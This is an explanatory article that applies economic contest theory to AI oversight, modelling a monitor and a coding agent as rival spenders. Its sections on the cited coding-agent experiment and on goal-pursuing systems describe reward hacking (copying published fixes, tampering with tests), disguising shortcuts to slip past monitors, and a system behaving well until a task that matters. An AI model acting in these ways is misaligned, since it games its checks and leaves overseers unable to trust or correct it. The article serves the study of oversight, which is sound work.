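# AI oversight as a costly contest: spending, escalation and the balance of capability

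## AI oversight as a contest between two spenders

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and stopping or correcting behaviour that its developers have disallowed. Human experts can do this well but cannot read everything, so developers increasingly give the checking to a second AI system. In some settings, the monitored system does better when the check fails. Economists would call such a setting a contest, a game in which each side spends resources it cannot recover to raise its chance of winning. They developed contest theory to study monopolies, tariffs, theft and lawsuits, and it gives formulas for how much each side spends and which side tends to win. Few researchers have applied it directly to AI oversight, so much of the application has to rest on the standard models, checked against experiments on AI systems.

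### A monitor and a coding agent

One example is the training of coding agents, AI systems that read, edit and run software on their own. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models, trained an agent with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high numerical reward more likely. The tasks came from real changes to public software projects, and the agent earned its reward if its code passed a set of tests. Because the tests checked only the finished code, an agent that found and copied the published fix would pass just like one that worked the problem out. The team had removed later changes from the project histories and cut network access where a task did not need it, but the agent still retrieved ready-made solution material in 4.32% of attempts. It passed the tests in 72.34% of those attempts, compared with 59.99% of all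 attempts.

The team then added a monitor that checked the full record of each attempt (commands, network requests, files opened, final code) for suspicious patterns, such as a search for the original fix, and reduced the reward when it found a match. A reviewing agent periodically searched recent attempts for shortcuts that no pattern yet covered, and recurring ones were added to the list. On three versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks, passes that involved a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, while passes with no flag rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Because these figures depend on what the monitor flagged, a shortcut that matched no pattern would count as a clean pass. The periodic reviews reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

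The Qwen Team's experiment can be read as a contest, though the team does not describe it that way. The monitor and the people who run it are the overseer (side 1), and the coding agent is the overseen system (side 2). The prize is the reward for a shortcut solution. The overseen system wins if the shortcut passes, and the overseer wins if it catches the shortcut. The two sides spend x1 and x2, and their effectiveness, a1 and a2, measures how much a unit of spending achieves. Their stakes, V1 and V2, are how much better off each side is if it wins than if it loses.

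The overseer's spending consists of the computing power used to read every attempt, the reviewing agent's work, and the staff time behind both. The overseen system's spending consists of the tokens (the small chunks of text a language model reads and writes) and working steps it uses for disguise, the training that improves its evasion instead of its programming skill, and any task it does worse because it also has to look innocent.

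Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, put numbers on the overseer's stake in a similar arrangement, where a "solver" answers a problem and an "auditor" may flag the answer as wrong. From the point of view of the person in charge, they value a wrong answer at 0.5 if the auditor catches it and −1 if it slips through, so the stake is 1.5 for each wrong answer. A false alarm reduces the value of a correct answer from 1 to −0.3. Agarwal and colleagues treat these values more as a ranking than as measured magnitudes. The solver's rewards come from a separate table, so V1 and V2 need not be equal.

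In their experiments, oversight also reduced the amount of useful work done, a loss that the overseer's computing bill does not include. On 400 new programming tasks, a solver trained with an auditor under changing rewards answered 56.75% wrongly, compared with 84% for a solver trained under one fixed reward. But it also declined to answer much more often and solved fewer tasks overall.

### Best responses and equilibria

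In game theory, a game is any situation in which each side's result depends on the other side's choice as well as its own. A side's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the other side is doing. If a monitor reads only the finished code, the coding agent's best response includes no effort to disguise its commands, because that effort would use resources without changing the result. If the monitor also reads the commands, some disguise may be worth the effort.

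An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. For example, an overseer might spend 100 units of computing on each task while the overseen system spends 40. If neither would do better by changing only its own amount, they are in equilibrium, even if both would prefer that each spend half as much. Economists call this equilibrium pure because each side settles on one definite amount.

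The game between solver and auditor described by Agarwal and colleagues has no pure equilibrium, because for every pair of definite choices, one side does better to switch. If the solver misbehaves and the auditor never checks, the auditor does better to start checking, since a catch earns more than a check costs. If the auditor always checks, the solver does better to behave. The checks then cost money and find nothing, so the auditor does better to stop, and the solver does better to misbehave again.

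The game has one mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomises at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching. Suppose, for illustration, that misbehaviour gains the solver 1 and a check that exposes it takes away 4. If the auditor checks one answer in four, the expected loss from misbehaving is also 1, so the solver does equally well whether or not it misbehaves. Suppose also that a check costs the auditor 1, a catch earns it 5, and false alarms carry no extra cost. If the solver misbehaves one time in five, a check earns 1 on average, which equals its cost, so the auditor does equally well whether or not it checks. Misbehaviour and checking therefore both continue at these average rates. When the two sides choose how much to spend, each sets a definite budget in a pure equilibrium and draws its budget at random in a mixed one.

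### From monopoly and theft to oversight

The idea that a struggle over a prize can use up the prize's value goes back to a puzzle about monopoly. Economists of the 1950s and 1960s denounced monopolies but found almost no harm when they measured it. Two studies of the United States estimated it at 0.07% and 0.01% of national output. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, the economist Gordon Tullock (2003) recalled the explanation he had offered in 1967. A firm that would earn a monopoly profit of $100 without its rivals might spend $99 to force them out. Its books would then show a profit of $1, and an economist who looked only at profits would find almost no cost of monopoly, because the cost is the $99 the firm spent.

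Tullock included theft in the same paper because thieves invest in stealing and victims invest in protection. This is the most useful part of the paper for AI oversight, because a monitor and a coding agent are much more like a householder and a burglar than like firms in a market. Defenders can spend large sums. Becker (1968) reported in *Crime and Punishment* that American governments spent over $4 billion on police, criminal courts and corrections in 1965, and that private parties spent about $2 billion more on alarms, guards and other protection. These totals exclude the thieves' own spending.

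Anne Krueger coined the term rent-seeking in a 1974 paper on firms competing for import licences. In 1980 Tullock modelled it formally as a kind of lottery in which each side's probability of winning is proportional to its effort, as restated in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022). Corchón's *The theory of contests* traces the field to these two papers and Gary Becker's work on lobbying, and describes how economists later applied the framework to other situations. Litigation is now a standard application, and Dickson and colleagues list it beside rent-seeking and violent conflict. The two parties to a lawsuit pay for lawyers and experts to sway a decision, but the facts may favour one of them before either has spent anything.

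This literature bears on how much the struggle over AI oversight consumes and whether spending settles at some level or keeps growing. Economists use "dissipation" to mean both sides' total spending as a share of the prize, which is 99% in Tullock's monopoly example. The Qwen Team argue that no fixed reward can stay effective as the agent's capability grows, and that verification has to develop along with the agent. Such endless revision need not mean endlessly rising spending, since a team could replace its list of patterns every month at the same monthly cost.

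The remaining question is how relative capability affects the contest. The capability ratio, a2/a1, is what the overseen system gets from a unit of spending divided by what the overseer gets. A better overseen model raises the ratio, and a better monitor lowers it. A large gap in capability could lead to heavy spending, or to little spending if the weaker side has little reason to try.

### What an AI system could have at stake

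An obvious objection is that firms and burglars have money to lose and aims to spend it on, while an AI system has no money and may have no aims.

The mathematics requires only that some process push side 2's behaviour towards whatever does better against the overseer, and that evasion use up something scarce. A thinking agent with wants can meet these conditions, but so can training. In Agarwal and colleagues' usage, a system has an "incentive" towards a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not anything in the system reasons about rewards. Still, "stake" and "cost" mean different things for different kinds of overseen side, of which there are at least three.

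The most modest is a policy, meaning a system's way of choosing actions, shaped by training rewards. Here V2 is the difference between the reward for a shortcut that passes and the reward for one that the monitor catches. If a disallowed behaviour earns nothing, there is no stake. In the Qwen Team's data, attempts that tampered with the testing machinery passed only 41.47% of the time, well below the overall rate, while attempts that retrieved ready-made solutions had a higher pass rate. These are correlations, and the retrieved solutions may have belonged to easier tasks, but they suggest that training would strengthen retrieval and let tampering fade.

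A trained policy's expenditure on evasion is the reward it gives up elsewhere, for instance by running out of steps before it finishes the task. If the developer's reward ignores length and the limits are generous, extra tokens of disguise don't reduce the policy's reward, but the developer still pays for them. The developer pays the computing bills of both sides, which has no parallel in Tullock's examples. x2 measured in lost reward can therefore differ from x2 measured in money, and a contest model has to specify which it uses.

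This reading holds only if the developer uses the monitor's output to train or select the agent. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of monitors for coding agents, points out that using a monitor as a training signal creates a feedback loop, because training changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect. If the monitor is kept out of training and the agent's weights don't change, there is no loop. Side 2's behaviour is then fixed, and the overseer faces an ordinary budgeting problem with no opponent, unless the developer later retrains the agent or chooses among agents based on the monitor's reports. Even within the loop, training may never reach the best response. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), observe that many current models probably finish training without learning shortcuts that would have been rewarded, because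 they never found them.

A second possibility is a system that pursues its own goals and takes the overseer into account. V2 is then the value of a successful evasion to those goals, which may far exceed the reward for a single task. The system's costs are the actions and tokens it could have used for something else, and the risk that developers will retrain or withdraw it if they catch it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can sometimes produce agents that stay coherent and goal-directed in situations they never met in training, though its own experiments use a deliberately simple toy setting.

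A contest model is difficult to apply here because V2 is hard to observe. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a coding agent could earn top reward in training with at least three kinds of motivation: seeking reward or something close to it, seeking some long-term end for which reward is a means, and following a patchwork of narrower habits. These motivations can be distinguished when reward and lasting influence require different actions. Suppose developers test a system by credibly offering high reward for a harmful act. A system that seeks reward accepts even if this reveals its motivation, while one that seeks influence declines to avoid detection. Mallen's follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. So a developer who measured exactly how much effort an agent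 put into evasion during training would still not know its stake in deployment.

The AI system's stake, V2, is not fixed either. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that when an AI system has an unintended preference that is cheap to satisfy, developers should satisfy it, so that getting around their control is no longer the best way for the system to fulfil it. This lowers V2 directly and may cost less than raising x1. A goal-pursuing system may also choose not to compete on a given task. It could behave well on a thousand tasks while waiting for one that matters. A model of any single task before that one would show no spending by the system, and an overseer relying on it would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

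The third kind of overseen side is a person who uses an AI system, such as a contractor whose coding agent produces work that must pass a client's automated review. The objection about money and aims does not apply here. V2 is the contractor's fee plus whatever a rejection would cost in future business, x2 is the bill for the agent plus the contractor's own time, and a2 is how much evasion a dollar of AI buys. The economics of crime and rent-seeking transfers most easily to this case, but the assumption of two fixed players is a weak point. A contractor can drop a client whose review is too strict and look for a laxer one, and an AI system that makes evasion cheap may draw in people who would not otherwise have tried it. The overseer therefore faces a population of opponents whose size depends on how well the overseer does.

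### Oversight without an opponent

Much oversight is not a contest under any of these readings. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI agent that chooses at each step whether to act on its own or ask, and a human who chooses whether to let it go ahead or to oversee. Oversight is costly there too, but the model is a template for cooperation, and an agent that asks at the right moment can leave both better off. Honest mistakes are not contests either. A coding agent that misreads an instruction has spent nothing on concealment, and a more thorough review gives it no reason to respond.

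The two contests also differ in what the spending buys. The $99 in Tullock's example produces nothing except a monopoly. In the Qwen experiment, the monitor cut flagged shortcuts and also raised unflagged passes by about 20 percentage points. To the extent that those passes were honest, part of the overseer's spending made the model a better programmer, so counting the monitor's whole budget as dissipation would overstate the loss.

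## How spending turns into a chance of winning

To predict how much each side will spend, a model needs a rule for how spending affects the chance of winning. Suppose a monitor spends 100 units of computing on a task and a coding agent spends 40 on disguising a shortcut. The monitor may still miss the shortcut, depending on how effective each side's units are and how much luck matters. A contest success function is a formula that turns both sides' efforts into each side's probability of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, compare it to production functions, which relate a factory's inputs to its output, except that here the inputs work against each other.

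### The ratio, difference and all-pay forms

Economists most often use the ratio form:

p1 = (a1x1)^r / ((a1x1)^r + (a2x2)^r)

Here p1 is the probability that the overseer wins, and 1 − p1 is the probability that the overseen system wins. A side's effective effort is its spending multiplied by its effectiveness. If the monitor spends 100 units and the agent spends 40 but gets twice as much from each unit, the capability ratio is 2 and the agent's 40 units count as 80 against the monitor's 100. At r = 1, the monitor wins 100/180 of the time, or about 56%.

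The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness. A side with twice its opponent's effective effort wins 59% of the time at r = 0.5, 67% at r = 1, 80% at r = 2 and 97% at r = 5. When r is close to zero, the result is nearly a coin toss. Jia and colleagues call contests with a low exponent noisy. In oversight, r would be low if detection depended mainly on whether the monitor happened to look at the right line of a long log.

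Decisiveness, r, also affects whether a small budget is worth having. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) showed that when r is 1 or less, each extra unit of effort adds less to a side's chance of winning than the one before. When r is above 1, each extra unit adds more than the one before until the chance of winning reaches (r − 1)/(2r), which is 25% at r = 2. In that case, against an effective effort of 100, the overseer's first 10 units give it a 1% chance, while going from 50 to 60 adds more than six percentage points.

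As r grows without limit, the ratio form becomes the all-pay auction, named after an auction in which losers also pay their bids. In this contest, the side with the higher effective effort always wins, whether the efforts are 101 and 100 or 1,000 and 100, and a coin toss decides a tie.

In the difference form, also called the logit form, the chance of winning depends on the gap between the efforts:

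p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(a2x2 − a1x1)))

The constant k sets how much a given gap in effort affects the chance of winning. At k = 0.04, a side that leads by 20 units wins 69% of the time, whether the efforts are 20 and 0 or 1,020 and 1,000. Under the ratio form with r = 1, that side wins 100% of the time in the first case and 50.5% in the second.

### Skaperdas's axioms

These formulas are assumptions, and economists have asked what would justify them. In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) derived the formulas that satisfy a set of general conditions on a contest, called axioms. In *Generalized Contest Success Functions*, Rai and Sarin (2007) restated six conditions that together lead to the ratio form.

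| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | The contestants' chances add up to 1 | Draws, such as a suspicious attempt that nobody resolves |
| Marginal effects | More effort always raises a side's own chance | Effort that backfires or changes nothing, and so the all-pay auction |
| Anonymity | Equal spending gives equal chances | Any built-in advantage, including unequal effectiveness |
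| Consistency | If some contestants drop out, the others keep their relative chances | A favourite between two sides that changes when a third leaves |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Chances in the smaller contest depend only on the efforts of those still in it | Any influence from an outsider's effort |
| Homogeneity | Multiplying everyone's effort by the same factor changes no one's chances | The difference form, and any head start |

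Under the first five conditions, each side's chance of winning is f(x) for its own effort x, divided by the sum of f over all sides, where f is some increasing function. Adding homogeneity makes f a power, x^r. In 1998, Derek Clark and Christian Riis dropped anonymity and obtained a version with unequal weights. Oversight needs this version because a monitor and an agent rarely get the same result from a unit of computing. Hausken (2016), in *Axiomatization of Group Contest Success Functions*, points out that the difference form follows if homogeneity is replaced by the condition that adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves their chances unchanged.

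The derivation does not establish the usual formula for a contest between one overseer and one overseen system. Its consistency and independence conditions concern subsets of contestants, so they restrict nothing when there are only two, and other rules also satisfy the remaining conditions. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, gives a two-contestant counterexample and notes that the usual formula follows only if the pair belongs to a larger contest.

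For example, the chance of winning could follow a normal curve in the logarithm of the effort ratio. If the curve is set so that a side with twice the effort wins 67% of the time, it stays close to the ratio form with r = 1 when leads are moderate. At a hundredfold lead, though, the weaker side wins 0.2% of the time under the normal curve and 1% under the ratio form. A developer can't use the axioms to determine how often a heavily outspent evader still gets through.

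Some oversight doesn't fit a two-sided formula. Suppose an overseer sends the most suspicious 1% of attempts to human reviewers. Each attempt competes with the others to look innocent, and a clumsy disguise may pass on a day when many others are clumsier. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) models contests with this structure. A contestant wins if its partly random performance clears a cutoff, which adjusts until the number of winners matches the number of prizes.

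### When one side spends nothing

Hirshleifer's main objection to the ratio form was that a side that spends nothing is certain to lose if its opponent spends anything. This rules out an equilibrium in which neither side spends, because either could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100% with the smallest outlay. It also rules out one in which only one side spends, because that side would cut its outlay towards zero, and the other would then gain by spending again.

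Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic, since countries live in peace and weaker parties surrender without losing everything. The difference form allows both. At k = 0.04, a side that spends nothing against 100 units still wins 1.8% of the time. If both sides value the prize at 100 and spend nothing, a first unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That is worth about 1, which is what the unit costs, so neither side gains by starting to spend. In another of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends 65.8 and wins 93.3% of the time, while the second spends nothing and keeps a 6.7% chance.

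He suggested that the ratio form suits struggles on an open field with full information, and that the difference form suits struggles where there are refuges, information is poor and the winner tires. Oversight of a coding agent looks more like the second kind, since the agent's record is long and the monitor can misread it.

The difference form is harder to work with than the ratio form. When both sides are equally effective, an extra unit of effort always raises one side's chance of winning by as much as it would raise the other's. If their stakes differ and each unit costs the same, they can't both settle on a fixed positive budget, so either one side spends nothing or at least one randomises its spending. Jia and colleagues say economists use the difference form less because it often has no pure equilibrium, and they attribute the ratio form's popularity largely to its mathematical convenience.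 Convenience is a reasonable ground for choosing a model, but it isn't evidence that real contests follow the ratio form.

Neither form fits the simplest oversight case well, in which an agent takes a shortcut without hiding it. Under the ratio form, any monitor, however little is spent on it, would catch this agent every time. In practice, a monitor like the Qwen Team's misses even an undisguised shortcut if no pattern covers it. The difference form gives the shortcut some chance of passing. But if there is also no monitor, both forms put that chance at 50%, whereas a shortcut that nobody checks for will pass.

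A head start for the overseen system fixes both problems. Yu derives a formula in which each side's effort term has a constant added to it, by applying the scaling condition only to the part of a side's influence that its effort creates. For oversight, one can give the constant, b2, to the overseen system alone:

p1 = (a1x1)^r / ((a1x1)^r + b2 + (a2x2)^r)

With no monitor, p1 is zero. With r = 1 and b2 = 10, an effective monitoring effort of 10 catches half of all undisguised shortcuts, and an effort of 90 catches 90%. If the agent then puts an effective effort of 40 into disguise, the monitor's effort of 90 catches only 64%. The constant b2 measures how easily an undisguised shortcut escapes detection, and a developer could estimate it by planting such shortcuts. Models of lawsuits include a related advantage for the side that the facts favour.

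### Ratings and board games

The exponent r is something researchers can measure when two systems play each other many times. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players, assigns each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. If the ratings are R1 and R2, the first player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((R2 − R1)/400))

The Elo formula is a contest success function in the difference form, with ratings in place of efforts. It becomes the ratio form if ratings rise with the logarithm of effort. If a player gains s points for every tenfold increase in effective effort, the rating gap is s times the base-10 logarithm of the effort ratio. Substituting this gap into the Elo formula gives the ratio form with exponent r = s/400. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) uses this conversion.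 When s is 400, r = 1 and a capability ratio of 2 always gives a rating gap of about 120 points.

Board games provided early measurements of how playing strength grows with computing power. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves with AlphaZero, a method that combines a network with a search through possible moves. Between random play and perfect play, the best networks gained about 510 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a fitted slope that was the same for boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Neumann and Gros used AlphaZero to train networks on Connect Four and Pentago, two games about lining up pieces, and measured how both network size and compute affected playing strength.

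| Game and input | Points per tenfold (s) | r | Wins with twice the input | Wins with ten times the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, training compute | 510 | 1.28 | 71% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training compute | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
| Connect Four and Pentago, network size | about 350 | 0.87–0.88 | 65% | 88% |

Jones wrote that a player needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two-thirds of the time, but this figure needs correcting. It would be right if a tenfold increase in compute added 400 points, but at 500 points, doubling compute gives a win rate of about 70%. Neumann and Gros noticed the same discrepancy and put the exponent for Hex at roughly 1.3. They could not explain why this was more than double their own exponent, but suggested the choice of games or the shape of the networks as possible causes. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) counts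 both studies among the earliest examples of such power laws in reinforcement learning.

These were small networks playing games with fixed rules, so their exponents illustrate the relation but shouldn't be used as estimates for modern monitors. Even in these games, the relation stops at perfect play, where more compute doesn't help. Elo ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, and it could fail in oversight if a monitor that catches one kind of disguise misses another that a weaker monitor would catch.

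A monitor and an evader also do different jobs, unlike two Hex players, so their skills may improve at different rates. If they do, no single r describes the contest. For example, if the exponent were 1 for the evader and 0.8 for the monitor, a tenfold increase in both budgets would multiply the evader's odds by about 1.6. This breaks the homogeneity axiom, under which the same proportional increase in both budgets leaves the odds unchanged. Researchers have since rated language models in oversight games, where the two roles can have separate slopes.

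Jones also found that training compute could replace compute used during play. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed per game by a factor of about fifteen, until there was no search left to cut. If monitors behave similarly, an overseer that has to read millions of attempts could save a lot of compute by training a better monitor once.

### When the best idea wins

The ratio form with r = 1 also follows from a simple model of search. Suppose each side draws ideas at random from the same pool, and the side with the best idea wins. If the overseer draws 100 ideas and the overseen system draws 40, each of the 140 is equally likely to be the best, so the overseer wins 100/140 of the time, or about 71%. This holds however quality varies within the pool. Effectiveness in this model is the number of ideas a side draws per unit of spending.

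Jia and colleagues trace this argument to work on research tournaments, in which firms run many trials and submit their best design. A closely related result covers patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery wins. Jones suggested that the search picture might explain the Hex results, crediting the idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, but said the match might be luck. The corrected figures weaken this explanation, since neither 1.28 nor 0.55 is close to 1. A looser version could still hold if the number of useful draws grows faster or slower than compute. For instance, the exponent would be below 1 if extra compute mostly turned up ideas the player already had.

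Oversight resembles a search contest when both sides are looking for the same thing. The Qwen Team's reviewing agent and coding agent, for example, raced to find each new shortcut. If each side finds things at random, at a rate proportional to its effective effort, the probability that the overseer finds the target first equals its share of the total effective effort. The comparison is imperfect because a coding agent that finds a shortcut first collects the reward only until the reviewer finds it too.

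This picture fails if the overseer and the agent draw their ideas from different pools. A weak monitor may never find the trick a stronger agent has used, however many times the developer runs it, and in that case spending more on the same monitor barely helps. Repeated runs of one model also tend to produce similar ideas, so a thousand runs may amount to far fewer independent draws. In other cases ingenuity hardly matters. The Qwen Team, for example, removed a whole class of shortcuts by cutting off network access. Similarly, an overseer that fully checks a random 10% of attempts will catch about 10% of the shortcuts that a full check exposes, however many ideas the agent considered before choosing one.

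## How much of the prize the contest consumes

Once we have a formula for the chance of winning, we can work out how much each side will spend. This is easiest when the overseer and the overseen system have the same stake, V, and are equally effective. Real monitors and agents are rarely so well matched, but this case shows how decisiveness, the number of contestants and the order of moves affect total spending.

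### Two equal sides

When a1 = a2, effectiveness cancels out of the ratio form. The overseer's expected payoff is then its chance of winning times its stake, minus its spending:

V · x1^r / (x1^r + x2^r) − x1

It pays the overseer to spend another unit as long as that unit adds more than 1 to the first term. At the best response, the last unit adds exactly 1:

V · r · x1^(r−1) · x2^r / (x1^r + x2^r)^2 = 1

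The overseen system faces the same condition with x1 and x2 swapped. If both sides spend the same amount, x, the left-hand side simplifies to rV/(4x), so

x = rV/4

Together the two sides spend rV/2, so dissipation, the share of the prize they spend, is r/2. With a prize of 100 and r = 1, each side spends 25, wins half the time and keeps 25 on average. At r = 2, each spends 50 and keeps nothing on average. Both sides spend more when r is higher because a small lead in spending then raises the chance of winning by more. For illustration, the exponents measured for training compute in board games would give a dissipation of about 28% for Connect Four and Pentago and 64% for Hex.

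Both sides would be better off if they could agree to spend less. If each spent 1, each would still win half the time and net 49 on average. But at r = 1, the best response to an opponent who spends 1 is to spend 9, which wins 90% of the time and nets 81 on average, so the agreement would not hold without enforcement.

The formula also implies that general progress in AI doesn't reduce spending on the contest. If better models make both sides ten times as effective per dollar, each still spends 25 and wins half the time. Doubling the stake doubles the spending, so the share of the prize consumed stays the same.

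### When decisiveness is above 2

At r = 3, the formula has each side spending 75, or 150 in total. Each side would win only 50 on average, so it would do better to spend nothing. But the ratio form rules out any equilibrium in which a side spends nothing, so no pair of definite budgets is stable.

Tullock's early work left open the possibility that contestants spend more in total than the prize is worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that in equilibrium total spending doesn't exceed the prize on average. Either side can always spend nothing, so its expected payoff in equilibrium is never below zero. The two expected payoffs add up to the prize minus expected total spending, so expected total spending can't exceed the prize.

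They also described how the sides randomize their spending instead of choosing fixed budgets. Suppose r = 3, the prize is worth three units, and spending comes in whole units. In equilibrium, each side spends nothing one time in seven, one unit three times in seven, and two units three times in seven. Their combined spending averages 86% of the prize's value. This share approaches 100% as the units get smaller relative to the prize. When the prize is worth 80 units, the share is at least 97.5%.

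Total spending varies widely around its average. In the three-unit example, both sides spend two units in 9 contests out of 49, and the total of four is more than the prize. *The incidence of overdissipation* (Baye, de Vries and Kovenock, 1999) found that total spending in an all-pay auction exceeds the prize half the time with two sides and 44% of the time with many. A developer whose monitor was in such a contest could therefore face a bill larger than the stake even if neither side made a mistake.

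### Why the prize is not always used up

Early writers on rent-seeking often assumed that contestants always consume the whole prize. They usually justified this by free entry, since someone else will join any contest that leaves its participants a profit. The formula partly supports this. With n equal contestants and r = 1, each spends (n − 1)V/n², for a total of (n − 1)/n of the prize. That is 50% for two contestants and 90% for ten, so contestants consume nearly the whole prize only when there are many of them.

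A much smaller group can consume as much of the prize if the contestants move one after another and see what others have already spent. In *Optimal sequential contests*, Hinnosaar (2018) proved that, with r = 1 and more than two equal contestants, disclosing earlier efforts to later contestants raises total effort. The table gives dissipation for simultaneous and sequential contests. The sequential figures for three, four and five contestants come from applying his method.

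| Contestants | All move at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 79% |
| 4 | 75% | 91% |
| 5 | 80% | 96% |
| 14 | 93% | over 99.99% |

Five contestants who move in sequence spend more in total than 24 who move at once, and 14 in sequence spend more than 16,000 at once. An early mover has a reason to spend more, because doing so discourages those who move later. The later movers cut back by less than the early mover adds, so the total goes up. With a prize of 100 and three contestants in sequence, the first spends 35.9, the second 26.3 and the third 16.7, compared with 22.2 each if they move at once.

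Two equal sides are an exception, because the order in which they move doesn't change what they spend. If the overseer moves first and spends x1, the overseen system's best response is √(100·x1) − x1. This is largest when x1 is 25, so small changes from 25 have almost no effect on the overseen system's spending. The overseer therefore gains nothing by moving away from 25, and the result is the same as when both sides move at once. Hinnosaar notes that order does matter when the two sides are unequal.

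Most oversight is a two-sided contest, even at large scale. A monitor that reads a million attempts at separate tasks is in a million such contests, each with a dissipation of r/2. The larger numbers apply when several agents compete for something only one can have, such as a single contract.

The contest consumes less of the prize when marginal costs rise with effort. Suppose that doubling a side's effort quadruples its cost. Effort then grows with the square root of spending, which halves the exponent on spending in the ratio form. A contest with r = 1 in effort therefore behaves like one with r = 0.5 in spending, and each side spends 12.5 instead of 25. More generally, if cost is proportional to effort raised to the power m, the contest consumes a share r/(2m) of the prize. An agent might face rising marginal costs if each extra layer of disguise interfered more with its task than the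 last. Computing bought at a fixed price per token would have the same effect if each additional token achieved less than the one before.

The share of the prize consumed can rise again depending on how each side sets its budget. When each side draws a fixed number of ideas and the best one wins, r is 1 and two equal sides consume half the prize. *Search Contests* (2026) models contestants who pay for one draw at a time and decide after each whether to stop. With no limit on draws, even two contestants consume the entire prize on average. An agent that keeps generating disguises until one looks good enough is closer to this case than to the fixed-draw case. A cap on attempts would limit spending. If each contestant could draw only once, each would spend only the cost of that draw.

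Outside the laboratory, by contrast, firms and lobbyists seem to spend far less on political favours than the favours are worth, a pattern economists call the Tullock paradox. Dickson and colleagues list several proposed explanations, including risk aversion, differences in how much contestants value the prize, and uncertainty about how many others are competing.

### Spending and waste

All the spending in Tullock's monopoly example is waste, but oversight can prevent harm, so some of the spending on it may be worthwhile.

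Suppose that without a monitor, a disallowed behaviour would always pass and the overseen system would spend nothing on disguise. A monitor that catches it with probability p1 is worth having for the overseer if

p1V1 > x1

With equal sides, a prize of 100 and r = 1, the overseer's expected winnings are 50 and its spending is 25. As long as the sides are equal, the overseer gains whenever r is below 2.

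Society also has to count the overseen side's spending. Let H be the harm to everyone when the behaviour passes, and G any gain to the overseen side that society would count as a benefit. The contest is worth having for society if

p1(H − G) > x1 + x2

When a contest only moves a profit from one firm to another, H equals G, and any spending is a loss. When the overseen side is an AI model in training, its gain is a higher reward score, which few people would count as a benefit. If G is zero and the sides are equal, the condition reduces to H > rV. With r = 1 and V = 100, the contest breaks even when H is 100, because it prevents 50 of harm on average and consumes 50. If the behaviour would also hurt customers and H is 300, the contest prevents 150 of harm on average and still consumes 50.

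A developer that pays the computing bills of both systems is in a similar position to society. If r = 1 and the harm to the developer equals the stake, it just breaks even, although the monitor's budget looks like good value on its own. Even a contest that at least breaks even may be worse than an alternative, such as removing the opportunity for the shortcut or not running the task.

Research on signalling also distinguishes private cost from social value. Signalling means taking a costly action to show a desirable quality, as when a worker earns a degree to show ability. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates how much of the benefit people use up by signalling. In a standard textbook case it is exactly half, and under the paper's main assumptions, making the signal harder to produce doesn't change the share. But employers can make better investments when they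 know who is able. In the paper's model of a labour market, this gain outweighs the cost of signalling if workers differ enough, or if abler workers can signal much more easily. Similarly, if an honest coding agent spent tokens documenting every command, whether that was wasteful would depend on what the developer could do once they knew the agent was honest.

### What people spend in the laboratory

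Experimenters can set the prize and the success function, then compare what people spend with the equilibrium. In an early experiment by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt, published in 1989, pairs of people competed for $8, with new pairs each round. At r = 1, each person spends $2 in equilibrium. People actually spent $2.24 on average, so a pair's combined spending averaged 56% of the prize instead of 50%.

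Millner and Pratt also tested r = 3. Using the formula that fails above r = 2, they expected each player to spend $6, but players spent only $3.34 each. Baye and colleagues recalculated the equilibrium as about $3.90, so players spent somewhat less than the equilibrium amount, and together they spent 84% of the prize. Players could add to their spending during each round, so the experiment doesn't quite match a model in which both sides choose once.

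*A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) reviews the large literature that followed. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) covers 30 studies of contests with r = 1. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72%, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10% to 256%.

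Overspending grows with the number of contestants. Sheremeta reports the overspending that Wooyoung Lim and colleagues found in groups of different sizes. One can use these figures to calculate the share of the prize that the contestants' spending consumed.

| Contestants | Equilibrium share | Overspending | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

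The median excess of 72% is probably too high for oversight, which is a contest between two sides, because the median includes contests among larger groups. Sheremeta's regression predicts an excess of about 22% when two people compete and each starts with a budget equal to the prize.

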